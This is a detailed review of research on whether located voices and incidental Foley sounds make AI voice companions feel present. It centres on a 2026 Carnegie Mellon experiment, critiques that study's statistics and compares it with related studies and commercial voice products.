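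The statements about the agent may be worth keeping, because a user can read "The agent found it easy to understand me" as a question about whether its replies made sense, without assuming that it has a mind. Biocca and Harms (2003), in *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2*, intended the questionnaire for artificial agents as well as people. But the main validation studies used human partners, so participants had no reason to doubt that their partner had a mind.

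In one of those studies, Harms and Biocca had 240 students spend about five minutes getting to know a stranger. Scores on four of the questionnaire's six parts differed between meeting in person and using technology, with co-presence averaging 5.11 in person and 4.51 through technology. The questionnaire did not rank video above text. Co-presence was 4.53 for video and 4.50 for text, and text scored higher on both message understanding and affective understanding. Harms and Biocca concluded that the questionnaire might be too insensitive, or that the differences predicted by theory might not exist. The 2026 experiment found no change on the two emotional parts, but since the questionnaire might miss real differences, this is only weak evidence that spatialization and Foley leave users' emotional responses unaffected.

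Questionnaire items that mention a room cause a further difficulty. A user who hears the agent clearly, but as a voice inside the head, may not know how to answer "I hardly noticed the agent in the room." Participants who have just heard footsteps circling them can also easily guess why a researcher is asking about the room.

### What behaviour could add

Researchers can also check for presence by measuring behaviour, which does not depend on how people interpret a question. Cheng and colleagues tracked how much participants turned their heads, how directly they faced the agent's position and how long that position stayed within their field of view. They also counted words and changes of speaker. Turning towards a sound shows that a listener has located it, but not that they feel someone is there, since people also turn when an object falls. Failing to turn does not necessarily mean that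 the agent feels absent, since people do not keep looking back at a friend sitting behind them.

Stronger signs would be participants facing the empty chair while speaking to the agent, glancing at it during a silence, or walking around it. Researchers could also record physiological arousal. In one study cited by Oh and colleagues, arousal was higher when players thought their computer-game opponent was human. For comparison, some participants could hear a radio play coming from the same chair. If they looked at the chair and walked around it just as often, the behaviour would be a response to a sound coming from the chair and not to a companion.

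## The experiment that tested located voices and incidental sounds

At Carnegie Mellon University, Cheng and colleagues tested the second premise, that spatialization and Foley raise co-presence, by having the same people talk to the same AI with and without each cue. Both cues made the agent feel more present, but Foley also made it seem less attentive and less likeable.

### Four versions of one agent

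The 24 participants, 13 women and 11 men aged 18 to 34, came from a university community. Most knew spatial audio well, and 17 had used it for more than 100 hours, but 11 had used voice agents for less than five hours in total. Each had four three-minute conversations, one with each version of the agent:

- a monaural voice without Foley, much like an ordinary voice call
- a spatialized voice without Foley, which moved around the room with no footsteps
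- a monaural voice with Foley, where neither the voice nor the noises had a location
- a spatialized voice with Foley, where each sound came from its own place in the room

The researchers varied the order, so that no version benefited from always coming first.

The room measured 4 by 3 metres. Before the conversations, participants walked around it and tried out the objects, for example by writing on the whiteboard and pouring a glass of water. The researchers wanted the room to be somewhat as familiar as a home, so that participants could match sounds to objects, but participants may also have learned what to listen for. They then sat on a swivel chair near the middle of the room, where they could turn but not get up. They listened through bone-conduction headphones while ten cameras tracked their heads.

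The agent ran on a Gemini 2.5 model from Google that takes in and produces speech directly. Its instructions were a single sentence describing it as an AI companion about to have a casual conversation. Participants drew their topics at random from a list that included the best gift they had ever received and their idea of a perfect day. The researchers left out topics likely to upset or excite people.

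To make the agent sound as if it had a body, one of the researchers recorded the path of their own head while walking around the room and doing seven activities, and the spatialized voice later followed that path. The activities were leafing through a book or magazine, writing on the whiteboard, building with toy blocks, pouring water, sorting and stapling papers, clicking a mouse, and typing. The researchers had in mind a colleague who occasionally moves about while chatting. But if the seven activities filled a three-minute conversation, the agent started a new activity about every 26 seconds. The sounds were also unrelated to the conversation, so the agent might begin stapling papers while a participant was telling a story.

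Besides having a location, the spatialized voice moved, carried the echoes of the room, and became muffled when the agent faced away. Any of these differences from the monaural voice could have affected the ratings. The experiment also does not show how people would respond to a companion that stays in one place.

### How the ratings changed

After each conversation, participants filled in the presence questionnaire and rated their impression of the agent. The table gives the effect of each cue as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the cue accounts for after removing the other effects and each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. A high value means that the cue shifted ratings consistently, but not necessarily by many points on the seven-point scale.

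| Rating | Spatialization | Foley |
|---|---|---|
| Co-presence, combined score | higher, 0.16 | higher, 0.16 |
| Co-presence, user's side | higher, 0.19 | higher, 0.23 |
| Co-presence, agent's side | higher, 0.07 | not significant, 0.05 |
| Attentional allocation, combined score | not significant | lower, 0.23 |
| Attentional allocation, user's side | not significant | lower, 0.21 |
| Attentional allocation, agent's side | not significant | lower, 0.11 |
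| Message understanding, combined score | not significant | lower, 0.11 |
| Affective understanding | not significant | not significant |
| Affective interdependence | not significant | not significant |
| Likeability | not significant | lower, 0.10 |
| Social attraction | not significant | lower, 0.09 |
| Preference among the four versions | not significant | lower, 0.08 |

Spatialization and Foley raised the combined co-presence score about equally, and their effects seemed to add together. Participants' own sense of sharing the room was stronger with both cues than with Foley alone (p = 0.041) or spatialization alone (p = 0.004), though Cheng and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory.

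The researchers found no sign that Foley worked better when it came from the right place. This is surprising if Foley works by tying the agent to a particular laptop or whiteboard, and it suggests that simply hearing someone do something helps. It also fits a guess that David Lindlbauer, one of the researchers, shared with Spice: sounds designed without much knowledge of the user's room might work as well. However, 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between located and unlocated Foley.

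It is also unclear whether the sounds had to come from the agent, because none of the four versions added an unrelated sound, such as a clock ticking in the corner. Foley may have raised co-presence by suggesting a body, or partly by drawing attention to the room, which every co-presence statement mentions.

Spatialization raised co-presence with no detectable loss of attention or liking. Neither cue affected the two emotional parts of the questionnaire, possibly because the topics were mild and there was little emotion for either side to pick up. A conversation about a bereavement might give a different result.

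The head-tracking data only weakly support the ratings. Participants turned their heads 12% more when the voice was spatialized, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in how directly participants faced the agent or how long it stayed in their field of view. If participants had located the agent and turned to look at it, they should have faced it more. The extra turning could mean that they were searching for it.

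### What participants said afterwards

In interviews after the last conversation, 13 participants said spatialization made the agent seem more present in the room, and four said it had made them turn to look. Others found the effect weak or confusing. Seven had trouble telling exactly where the agent was, and five found its movements disorienting or distracting, but two liked them. One participant suggested keeping the agent in one place, such as on the couch.

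Opinions of Foley were more divided. Ten participants said it added to the feeling of sharing a room, but 13 thought it made the agent seem distracted. These groups could overlap. One person spoke of anxiety and disrespect. Three felt the sounds were unrelated to the room, and two took them for background noise on a call. Several thought Foley could work if the agent used it less.

These numbers count only the participants who brought up each point. The interviews were partly structured, so the 11 who did not call the agent distracted may also have thought it was. One researcher first coded the transcripts, and colleagues then helped refine the themes.

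According to Spice, Jarod Bloch, the student who recorded the Foley, had played the sounds so often that he thought he was used to them. After the team adjusted the toy blocks, he still caught himself thinking that somebody was playing with them. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the earlier distinction between feeling that someone is there and believing it.

### Why Foley made the agent seem inattentive

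Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss of attention mainly to a broken social norm, since it seems rude to staple papers while someone is talking to you. Five participants said that people do not behave this way in conversation, and one objected to a conversation partner "messing with Lego blocks". Most participants were probably in or near the age group that, according to the preprint on generational differences, no longer responds socially to computers. Even if that preprint is right about desktop machines, people in this group may still respond socially to a voice that moves about.

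The sounds may also have distracted participants or covered some of the agent's words. The ratings give this some support, since Foley had a larger effect on participants' sense of their own attention (0.21) than on their sense of the agent's (0.11). If rudeness were the only problem, the agent's perceived attention should have suffered most, and participants' own attention would have fallen only in reaction.

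This comparison is suggestive at best, because Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the two effects differed. Some participants may also have refused to credit software with attention and given it the same low score every time, which would shrink the effect on the agent's side. The wording also matters, because one statement was about whether the participant was easily distracted "when other things were going on", and the versions without Foley had very little else happening in them.

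Distraction does not explain everything either. Participants felt the agent understood them less well when Foley was added (0.09), although the AI model had no information about the sounds, so its replies presumably made as much sense as they did without them. Participants may have assumed that someone shuffling papers was not listening, or general irritation may have lowered all their ratings.

Foley seems to have done more harm when it had no location. It significantly reduced social attraction only when the sound was monaural, and its effect on attention also appears to have been larger in that condition. If rudeness were the main problem, spatial foley might be expected to do more harm, since being ignored by someone in the room is worse than hearing unexplained noises. But a listener who heard the monaural version as a phone call could still think the caller was rude to type. Spatialization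 may also have made the noises easier to separate from the voice, which would support the distraction explanation.

Poor timing could have contributed in either case. A participant suggested playing the sounds in quieter moments, and Yi Fei Cheng told Spice that linking them to the conversation might make the agent seem less distracted. Timing alone does not explain why a badly timed sound does harm, since a burst of typing could cover a word or seem like an insult. But if timing is most of the problem, designers could keep the sounds and play them at better moments.

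The activity probably matters as well. Building with toy blocks during a conversation is harder to justify than working in the kitchen, where, as one participant pointed out, people can be doing something and still listen to you. Cheng and colleagues suggest that someone doing chores might welcome the sounds of an agent sharing the work.

To separate these explanations, researchers could play the same recordings at the same volume and change only who seems to be making the noise. Some participants would hear the agent typing, and others would hear a second person typing at the same laptop while the agent sat and talked. If the problem is rudeness, the agent should seem less attentive only when it is the one typing. If the problem is distraction, participants' own attention should fall equally in both cases.

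The same experiment could play the sounds while the agent spoke, while the participant spoke, or during pauses. The sounds should make the agent harder to hear mainly when they play over its speech, and should seem rude mainly when they play while the participant is talking. Participants could then answer questions about what the agent had told them, to measure how much they understood without relying on their impressions. In another version, the agent could mention that it was writing down the participant's suggestion just as the pen began to squeak, so that the sound would be equally distracting but would suggest that the agent was paying attention.

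### How well the statistics hold up

The presence questionnaire had five parts, each with a score for the user's side, a score for the agent's side and a combined score. Cheng and colleagues tested each of these 15 scores for an effect of spatialization, an effect of Foley and an interaction between them, for a total of 45 tests. If neither cue had any effect, about two of the tests would still give p-values below 0.05 on average. They found 13, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, but some of the 13 could still be false positives.

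The Bonferroni correction is a strict way to deal with this. It divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0011. The six results that pass are the effects of both cues on the user's side of co-presence and on the combined co-presence score, and the effects of Foley on the user's own attention and on the combined attention score. The effects on the agent's perceived attention (p = 0.006) and on message understanding (p = 0.003 at best) do not pass. The effect on likeability (p = 0.008), which is not among the 45 tests, would not pass either.

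The correction is too strict here because the scores overlap, with each combined score made up of the other two. Even so, the evidence that Foley raises co-presence and lowers attention overall is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the agent itself seem less attentive. The explanation based on rudeness depends most on that last effect.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the ratings as if each cue affected everyone equally, apart from random variation. They report 69 degrees of freedom for error, which is the 96 ratings (four from each of 24 people) minus 24 for the participants and three for the effects. A test that allowed Foley to affect each person differently would have only 23. The interviews suggest that people did differ, since some liked the sounds and others found them rude. If so, the published tests overstate how certain the average effect of Foley is.

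#### A disputed method

Cheng and colleagues analyzed the questionnaire ratings with the aligned rank transform, a method for testing two or more factors when the data do not suit an ordinary analysis of variance. To test Foley, the method takes the difference between each rating and the average for that version of the agent, then adds the estimated effect of Foley. For example, if a participant gives a 6 to a version with Foley that averages 4.5, the difference is 1.5. If the versions with Foley average 0.4 above the overall mean, the result is 1.9. The software does this for all 96 ratings, ranks the results and runs an analysis of variance on the ranks. It then repeats the process for spatialization and for the interaction.

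Wobbrock, Elkin and colleagues, who developed the software, maintain in *ARTool* that the aligned rank transform keeps false positives at an appropriate rate. Tsandilas and Casiez disagree in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* and recommend abandoning the method. In one of their examples, 12 imaginary participants rate their efficiency at tasks that vary in difficulty and technique, and neither factor has a real effect. The aligned rank transform gave p-values of 0.0011 and 0.00016 for the two factors, while every other method they tried gave 0.18 or more. In larger simulations, they found too many false positives on scales with five, seven and 11 levels. The method worked as intended only with continuous data, equal variances and effects that add together.

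The problem is probably milder in this experiment than in that example, because Tsandilas and Casiez found that it shrinks as the number of possible values grows. A single seven-point rating has seven possible values, but the average of the eight co-presence ratings has 49, and the average of the six attention ratings has 37. The preference ranking is more doubtful because it has only four. The interactions also deserve caution, because in the simulations a real effect of one factor could make the method find an interaction that does not exist. That weakens the evidence that Foley did more harm in the monaural versions.

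Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, counted 60 uses of the same statistical method in the 94 papers they examined from the 2024 edition of the conference where Cheng and colleagues presented their work. They object that the method averages ratings before ranking them, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. They recommend ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the ratings. Reanalysing the 96 sets of ratings with ordinal regression would be an easy way to check the main results.

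#### Power and slips in the text

Before the experiment, Cheng and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a "small" effect, which they defined as f = 0.25. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose benchmarks most researchers use, called that value medium. Tsandilas and Casiez give the formula for converting f to eta squared:

η² = f² / (1 + f²)

An f of 0.25 gives an eta squared of about 0.06. Cohen's small effect, f = 0.1, gives about 0.01, and the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. This matters little for the large effects on co-presence, but it means that "no significant effect" does not rule out a small one.

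In the published version, Cheng and colleagues write that ratings of message understanding were higher with Foley, then conclude in the next sentence that Foley reduced understanding. The rest of the paper is consistent with the conclusion, so "higher" is almost certainly a mistake. The effect size for head turning also looks wrong, because it is given as 0.03 but the reported test statistic implies 0.06.

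### Whether the agent became more engaging

In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Shows Audio Can Make AI More Engaging and Human*, Lindlbauer says the results clearly demonstrate that "adding spatial and Foley effects increases your engagement". He is right if engagement means feeling that the agent is in the room.

Cheng and colleagues measured conversational engagement by counting words and changes of speaker, and neither count increased. Conversations averaged 404 words, of which participants spoke 160 and the agent 244. Foley reduced the total by 20 words, or about 5%, which they interpret as slightly lower engagement. Spatialization had no significant effect on either measure.

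The drop in words is weak evidence too. Its p-value was 0.04, and neither the participants' words nor the agent's fell significantly when counted separately. Every conversation lasted three minutes, so the word count doesn't measure whether people would have chosen to talk for longer or come back the next day, which is closer to engagement with a companion. The nearest measure of that is the social attraction score, which includes the statement "I would enjoy a casual conversation with this agent again" and fell with Foley. Participants also ranked the versions with Foley lower, without being told how the versions differed.

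Lindlbauer also says that the audio made the assistant seem more humanlike. The questionnaire had no statement about this, so the evidence comes from the interviews. Two participants said that the cues made the agent seem more human. One of them compared the version with both cues to talking to a friend, and the version with neither to a robotic customer service call. The complaints about rudeness also suggest that participants saw the agent as humanlike, since people don't expect good manners from an appliance.

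In the experiment's ratings, only Foley reduced attention and other social factors. An abstract on Cheng and colleagues' project page attributes these reductions to both cues, which makes spatialization sound worse than it was. The difference matters to a company designing a companion, because it could spatialize the voice and leave out Foley sounds such as typing.

### What the experiment can say about trust and attachment

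The experiment measured trust only as one of five ratings averaged into a likeability score, along with attractiveness, competence, extroversion and likeability itself. The score was lower with Foley, but it could have fallen without any change in trust, which Cheng and colleagues do not report separately. Trust may have fallen too, since the five ratings were fairly consistent with one another.

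Even a separate trust rating would not have shown overtrust, because the researchers did not have the agent give advice or answer questions where it might be wrong. They did not measure attachment either, and 12 minutes of conversation would hardly be enough for a bond to form.

The spatialized voice without Foley is the version to study next for anyone worried about attachment, because it felt more present and participants seemed to like it no less. The likeability finding is uncertain because the study had so few participants. The estimated effect of spatialization on likeability was almost zero, but a rough 95% interval runs from a medium-sized fall to a medium-sized rise.

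## What other studies of voice location and incidental sound found

Other experiments support spatialization better than they support Foley. But most tested people listening to other people, often with several voices to tell apart and a picture of each speaker. A companion has one voice and no picture, and its user knows it is a machine, so results from video meetings may not apply.

### Human voices in meetings and calls

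The result closest to that of the 2026 experiment comes from a study of video meetings. In *Hear We Are*, Nowak, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2023) put employees of a large technology company into groups of four to six strangers. Each group met twice for 30 minutes, wearing wired headphones, and had to agree on the most useful items for surviving in a desert or on the moon. The voices were in mono in one meeting, and in the other they were spread from left to right in the same order as the faces on the screen.

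With spatial audio, agreement with the statement "I felt as if I were sharing the same space as the group" rose from 5.60 to 6.01 on a seven-point scale. Participants also found it easier to understand each other's thoughts (6.51 against 6.23). Agreement with the other ten statements about social presence, including the two about attention and the four about feelings, did not change significantly. Cheng and colleagues used a version of the same questionnaire and found a similar pattern for spatialization.

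The evidence from the meetings is weaker than you would expect from a sample of 75. Nowak and colleagues tested 12 statements about presence, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004. Neither result, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.016, would meet it. The 75 people also came from only 15 groups, and a lively or awkward meeting would have affected everyone in it. The researchers recruited 213 people but lost most of them to unfinished questionnaires, missing data and technical faults. People who found the spatial version irritating may have been less likely to finish. On the other hand, 11 of the 12 averages were higher with spatial audio, and most were already above 6 in mono, which left little room for improvement.

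A shared space also means something different in a video meeting. The software placed the voices in a simulated room, so participants who agreed with the statement may have been reporting telepresence.

Although participants felt more present with spatial audio, fewer than half preferred it, and almost as many preferred mono. Some saw spatial audio as a gimmick, and some complained that they were confused about where people were.

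Familiarity with a voice may reduce the benefit of giving it a location. Nowak and colleagues describe an earlier three-way video system that played each remote voice from its own loudspeaker, with no significant difference from mono. They suggest that open loudspeakers weakened the effect, or that the participants already knew each other's voices and needed location less to tell them apart. A companion's user would know its voice well after a few days.

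Studies of calls without video are closer to the case of a voice-only companion. *Talk to me* (2010), by Dicke, Aaltonen and colleagues, examined how audio quality affects social presence. According to Nowak and colleagues, it found that spatial sound was the best way to create a strong sense of social presence in an audio-only system. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the study did not tie the voices to places in the listener's physical surroundings. It therefore supports the idea that a voice's direction adds to social presence when there is nothing to see, but it does not show that a caller can seem to be sitting in a particular chair.

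### Easier to follow or more present?

Some benefits of spatial audio have little to do with companionship. When several people talk, their voices are easier to separate if each comes from a different direction. Lecture slides from the German technical university TU Ilmenau (2024) attribute this partly to "better-ear listening", in which a listener relies on whichever ear receives the clearer signal. The slides also mention that listeners better remember who said what.

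In *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025), Geleta, Sodoma and Gamper measured how much 47 Microsoft employees understood of recorded video calls between two people speaking Greek, Kannada, Mandarin or Ukrainian, none of which the listeners knew well. An English translation played over a quieter version of the original speech. The set-up imitated machine translation, but the English was in human voices, recorded by the bilingual speakers themselves.

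Listeners answered 75.8% of the questions about the conversation correctly when each translated line came from the speaker's side of the screen, and 59.5% when both ears received the same signal. The gain of 16 percentage points is large, but smaller than the doubling of comprehension that Geleta and colleagues report. Only the odds of a correct answer doubled, from about 1.5 right answers for every wrong one to 3.1.

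Accuracy improved most clearly on questions about people's roles and identities, from 39.6% to 62.7%. Surprisingly, it did not improve significantly on questions about whether the left or right speaker had said something. The speakers' sex made more difference to those questions, which listeners got right 85.2% of the time when a man and a woman were talking, but 46.2% of the time when both speakers were of the same sex.

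Listeners also rated the spatial versions as more immersive and engaging, though not as more satisfying overall. These ratings are weak evidence about presence, because they came from a single statement and the researchers did not use a social presence questionnaire. Ratings of immersion and ease of understanding also varied together so closely that they were almost indistinguishable. People may have felt more immersed simply because the conversation was easier to follow.

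The same could be partly true of the video meetings, where understanding and the sense of shared space rose together. This explanation is less likely for the 2026 experiment, where spatialization raised co-presence without a detectable change in message understanding. Participants heard only one voice, speaking their own language, so spatialization could do little to make the speech clearer. A companion whose voice has a location might be easier to follow when a television is on or other people are talking, but that would make it more convenient, not necessarily better company.

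### Virtual reality

Two studies of conversation between two people in virtual reality give little sign that a located voice creates presence by itself. Immohr, Rendle and colleagues ran a pilot, *Proof-of-Concept Study to Evaluate the Impact of Spatial Audio on Social Presence* (2023), then followed it with *Evaluating the Effect of Binaural Auralization on Audiovisual Plausibility and Communication Behavior* (2024). In the later experiment, pairs worked together on a task that encouraged them to talk and move at the same time, which should have made spatial hearing more useful. They heard each other either through binaural sound, which gives each ear a different signal to convey direction, or with the same signal in both ears.

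Participants preferred the binaural version when they compared the two directly, but the researchers found no significant difference in social presence, in how plausible the scene seemed, or in how people talked and behaved. They suggest that spatial audio may not affect a two-person conversation when the task does not depend on where anyone is.

This is a serious problem for the second premise, because chatting with a companion also involves two parties and seldom depends on location. The main difference is that people in virtual reality can see where their partner is, so the sound has little to add. The experiment described earlier, in which physical closeness increased social presence only when partners could not see each other, fits this explanation, as does the finding about audio-only calls. On this view, a located voice should matter most when there is nothing to look at, and adding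 an avatar to a companion would reduce the effect of its spatial audio.

Studies of group conversations have given mixed results. *Feeling that I was Collaborating with Them* (2024), a review of 20 years of research on working together in virtual reality, describes a study of groups of three in which binaural audio increased social presence, smoothed turn-taking and made participants more aware of where their partners were. But Rendle, Immohr and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Audiovisual Realism on Communication Behaviour in Group-to-Group Telepresence*, found few significant effects of spatial audio in groups of four, where some people were physically together and others appeared as avatars. More realistic avatars had clearer benefits, improving ratings of togetherness, naturalness and how well people understood each other. This fits the idea that vision dominates when it is available,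 but does not explain why spatial audio helped groups of three. The number of voices alone cannot explain the difference, since a group of four has more voices to separate.

### When the voice belongs to a machine

A 2009 experiment by Leila Takayama, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass tested the effect of a machine's voice location more directly. Forty people worked with a robot that either agreed or disagreed with them. Its voice came from its body or from a separate box. When the robot disagreed, people liked it better if its voice came from the box.

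The location of a voice can therefore change how people receive a message, and a voice that comes from a body is not always better. One explanation is that disagreement feels less personal from a distance. If so, a companion that contradicts its user from the next chair might cause more resentment than one speaking from across the room. This would also fit Reeves and Nass's view that closeness intensifies an encounter.

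However, the researchers told participants that the system making the decisions was located where the voice came from, so moving the voice to the box also moved the apparent decision-maker there. Participants may have blamed the box rather than the robot for the disagreement, in which case what they had been told mattered more than the voice's location. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to move the voice while telling everyone that the decisions came from the same place. A companion's user may well know that it runs on remote servers, wherever its voice seems to come from.

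The sample was also small. If the 40 people were divided equally among the four versions, each group had ten, as in the original politeness experiment, whose result failed to replicate. The 2009 result is about liking rather than presence.

The height a voice comes from might matter as well as its distance. In *Throwing voices*, Takayama and Nass (2010) examined the psychological impact of the height from which technology projects a voice, giving conference calls and mass presentations as examples. Height is also an issue for a companion, whose voice would come from about ear level if it seemed to sit beside the user and from above if it seemed to stand.

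### Sounds attached to people and robots

Evidence about Foley is harder to find, because most research on incidental sound is about how it changes people's impression of someone they can see. *Audio Personas* (Tao, Ye et al., 2025) tested whether a sound affects that impression more when it seems to come from the person's body.

Each of the 64 participants watched two research assistants walk back and forth, one at a time, and tried to spot a change in their name tags. Headphones played a sound when each assistant appeared, pleasant for one (a brook or a forest) and unpleasant for the other (buzzing or a hurricane). For half of the participants, the sound moved with the assistant and grew louder as he approached. For the rest, it seemed to come from a loudspeaker in the room. The table shows the average ratings of the assistants, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

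| Rating | Body, pleasant | Body, unpleasant | Loudspeaker, pleasant | Loudspeaker, unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | 3.27 | 2.75 | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Likeability | 3.42 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.22 |
| Threat | 1.47 | 2.09 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| Dominance | 2.16 | 2.75 | 1.94 | 2.28 |

People rated the assistants more favourably with pleasant sounds than with unpleasant ones. Attaching the sound to the body did not significantly affect any of these ratings or change the effect of pleasantness. The gaps between pleasant and unpleasant sounds do look wider in the body group. For social attraction, for example, the gap was 0.52 points with the body and 0.28 with the loudspeaker. Only the first was significant, but this does not show that the two gaps differ. When Tao and colleagues tested that directly, the p-value was 0.32. With 32 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate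 difference.

Location did affect how people described the assistants. When Tao and colleagues asked for drawings and written impressions, 20 of the 32 people in the body group included the sound, compared with 6 of 32 in the loudspeaker group. One participant wrote that an assistant's nature sounds went well with his brown jumper and green hat. But the researchers had told participants they might hear sounds people had chosen to attach to themselves, so they had a reason to treat a sound coming from a body as a clue to its owner's character. The loudspeaker group had also heard the sounds while exploring the room before the task, so they knew the sounds belonged to the room.

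The experiment had no silent version, so it cannot show whether the brook improved people's impressions or the buzzing worsened them. It also did not measure presence. Forest sounds that follow someone around are not much like Foley either, because bodies don't normally make them. Still, the experiment suggests that a companion's sounds could affect how much people like it even if they do nothing for co-presence, so rain on a window might help even though stapling did not.

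An earlier part of the same project gives some support to the complaints about typing. Tao and colleagues suggest that people could use sounds such as keyboard clicks to show that they are busy. If listeners understand typing that way, a companion's typing during a conversation would signal that it should not be disturbed. The researchers also asked eight people with audio production experience where they would want to use such sounds. Seven thought the sounds would be least useful in private settings, such as the home. One called them an unnecessary complication there, and another expected to feel more disconnected from the people in the conversation. But they were talking about sounds attached to friends who were already in the room, whereas a companion has no other way to show that it has a body.

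A robot's motors and movements make noise that nobody designed, which researchers call "consequential" sound. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier studies found that this noise can influence how competent, trustworthy and human-like a robot seems. Motor noise is a poor substitute for footsteps, though, because it comes from a body the listener can already see and reveals that the body is a machine.

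Listeners may also want to see what is making a noise. Ehret, Bönsch and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual Coherence*, put 27 people in a virtual seminar room with six virtual classmates and played background sounds. The source of each sound was invisible, visible but still, or visibly moving. Participants' ratings favoured moving sources, particularly for sounds made by the classmates, although seeing the source did not affect listening effort. A companion's Foley always has an invisible source, which could help explain why two participants in the 2026 experiment took it for background noise on a call. But the finding may not apply fully to companions used at home, where people often hear someone they cannot see. In a virtual room full of visible people, a sound without a visible source seems like a mistake.

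### How much the other studies add

The best independent support for spatialization comes from the video-meeting study and the 2026 experiment, which both found a stronger sense of shared space but no detectable gain in attention. The two studies differed in almost everything else, including whether the other party was human. But they relied on similar questions, and people who hear a voice plainly coming from one side may agree with a statement about space even if they feel no more company. A behavioural measure showing the same effect would make the finding more convincing.

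The virtual reality findings are the main evidence against the idea that spatialization generally raises co-presence. If they arose because participants could see their partners, spatialization should raise co-presence when an agent is only heard and have much less effect when the same agent also appears as an avatar. An experiment could test this by playing the same voices from the same positions, with and without a visible avatar. If spatialization made no difference even without an avatar, the 2026 result would seem more likely to be due to the study's small sample or moving voice.

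None of these studies is similar enough to confirm or contradict the 2026 result for Foley. Tao and colleagues did find something similar in one respect. In both experiments, adding or changing a sound affected people's ratings, but there was no clear sign that the effect depended on the sound coming from the right place. If that holds for companions, a developer could produce much of the effect of Foley, including the harm, through ordinary earphones, without head tracking or any knowledge of the user's room.

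## Whether the effect carries over to commercial assistants and companions

The third premise is that people would feel the same co-presence with a product they used at home for months. Nobody seems to have tested this, but we can compare the products available in December 2026 with what the experiment needed, and consider how each difference between laboratory and home would probably change the result.

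Cheng and colleagues say that a version people could use outside the laboratory would have to capture the user and the room in three dimensions, render spatial audio, and find or synthesise suitable sounds. Consumer products can already handle much of the audio, but most have very little information about the room.

### What products can do now

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Since July 2026, ChatGPT Voice has used a model that listens and speaks at the same time. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, wait through a pause, or keep quiet when asked. These behaviors could make the assistant seem more attentive, the quality that Foley harmed most in the 2026 experiment, but they don't give it a location in the room. The announcement mentions neither a located voice nor incidental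 sounds. Since September, other developers have been able to build on the same model for $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of the reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

The start-up Sesame designs its characters for voice first. Its *Voice your curiosity* introduces two new characters, Simone and Charlie, alongside Maya and Miles, and describes an app usable without looking at the screen. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's speech model responds within 200 to 300 milliseconds and is designed for human-like interruptions and pauses. A hesitation can suggest thought, and an audible breath would suggest a body, but neither indicates where the speaker is.

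Glasses without a display are among the devices Cheng and colleagues had in mind. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses with and without displays, lists the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 and the Solos AirGo V2 as audio-first systems. Google and Samsung have developed a rival pair, which goes on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December, according to ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026). These glasses have no screen and play everything through built-in speakers, according to 9to5Google's *These are the first Android XR audio glasses* (2026). Their software could in principle use the cameras to recognise a chair or a laptop and place a voice there.

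Some earphones can already keep a sound in place when the listener's head turns. MacRumors' *AirPods With Cameras Could Bring Improved Spatial Audio Head Tracking* (2026) notes that sensors in Apple's current AirPods track the wearer's head for spatial audio. Software code suggests that a future model with cameras could also detect the position of the display its wearer is looking at. Apple has not released that model, and MacRumors' *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods* gives 2027 as the expected release year.

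A system that tracks only head rotation can place the voice correctly for a user who sits still, but not for one who walks around. Suppose a user faces the companion's chair from two metres away, then steps one metre to the right without turning. The chair is now about 27 degrees to the left, but the system would still play the voice from straight ahead, so the companion would seem to have moved sideways with the user.

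The table shows what each type of product could do, judging by its hardware.

| Product | Cues it could produce | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app with ordinary earphones | Natural timing, Foley without a location, a voice to one side that turns with the head | Head tracking and knowledge of the room |
| Earphones with head tracking | A voice that keeps its direction when the user turns | The user's position and a map of the room |
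| Display-less glasses with cameras | Voice and Foley heard alongside the real sounds of the room, perhaps matched to visible objects | Probably a lasting map of the room |
| Smart speaker | A voice with a real location and real echoes | A way to move the voice or put footsteps elsewhere |
| Mixed-reality headset | Located voice and Foley that allow for the user's movements | A form that people would wear all day for conversation |

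Cheng and colleagues point to headsets such as the Meta Quest, which already track the user and have basic information about the surroundings. But a headset has a display, so its maker has less reason to rely on sound alone. None of the product pages for these assistants, glasses and companions mentions spatial Foley, though a smaller app may already use it.

### Office noise as a product feature

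Several companies that provide software for AI phone calls already let developers play background noise, without a spatial location, behind the agent's voice. This is the closest commercial practice to the sounds in the experiment. Alibaba Cloud's *Set background sound for calls* (2025) lists café chatter, office noise and street sounds as options "to make the agent sound more human-like". It recommends office sounds for customer service, and cafés or parks for "virtual dating or companionship scenarios".

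In ElevenLabs' *Audio environment*, a developer can choose a typing sound that loops for the whole conversation and continues when the user interrupts. The agent does not receive this sound as input. The default volume of the typing is 0.15 relative to the agent's speech, or about 16 decibels quieter if the figure refers to amplitude. At that level, it would probably mask few words, but it would still suggest that the agent kept working while the user was speaking.

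LiveKit's *Background audio* describes a typing sound that plays only while the agent is in its "thinking" state. The sound corresponds to something the system is doing and fills a silence that the user might otherwise mistake for a fault. A user who has just asked a question may hear the typing as work on the answer rather than a lack of interest.

Vapi plays office noise by default on phone calls but not on web calls, according to its *Class* reference for developers. Google Cloud also offers ambient sound, intended to make conversations more natural. Dasha, another provider, promotes background noise to developers as a way to make agents sound as if they are calling from a real location and to increase trust, but its documentation cites no experiment to support this.

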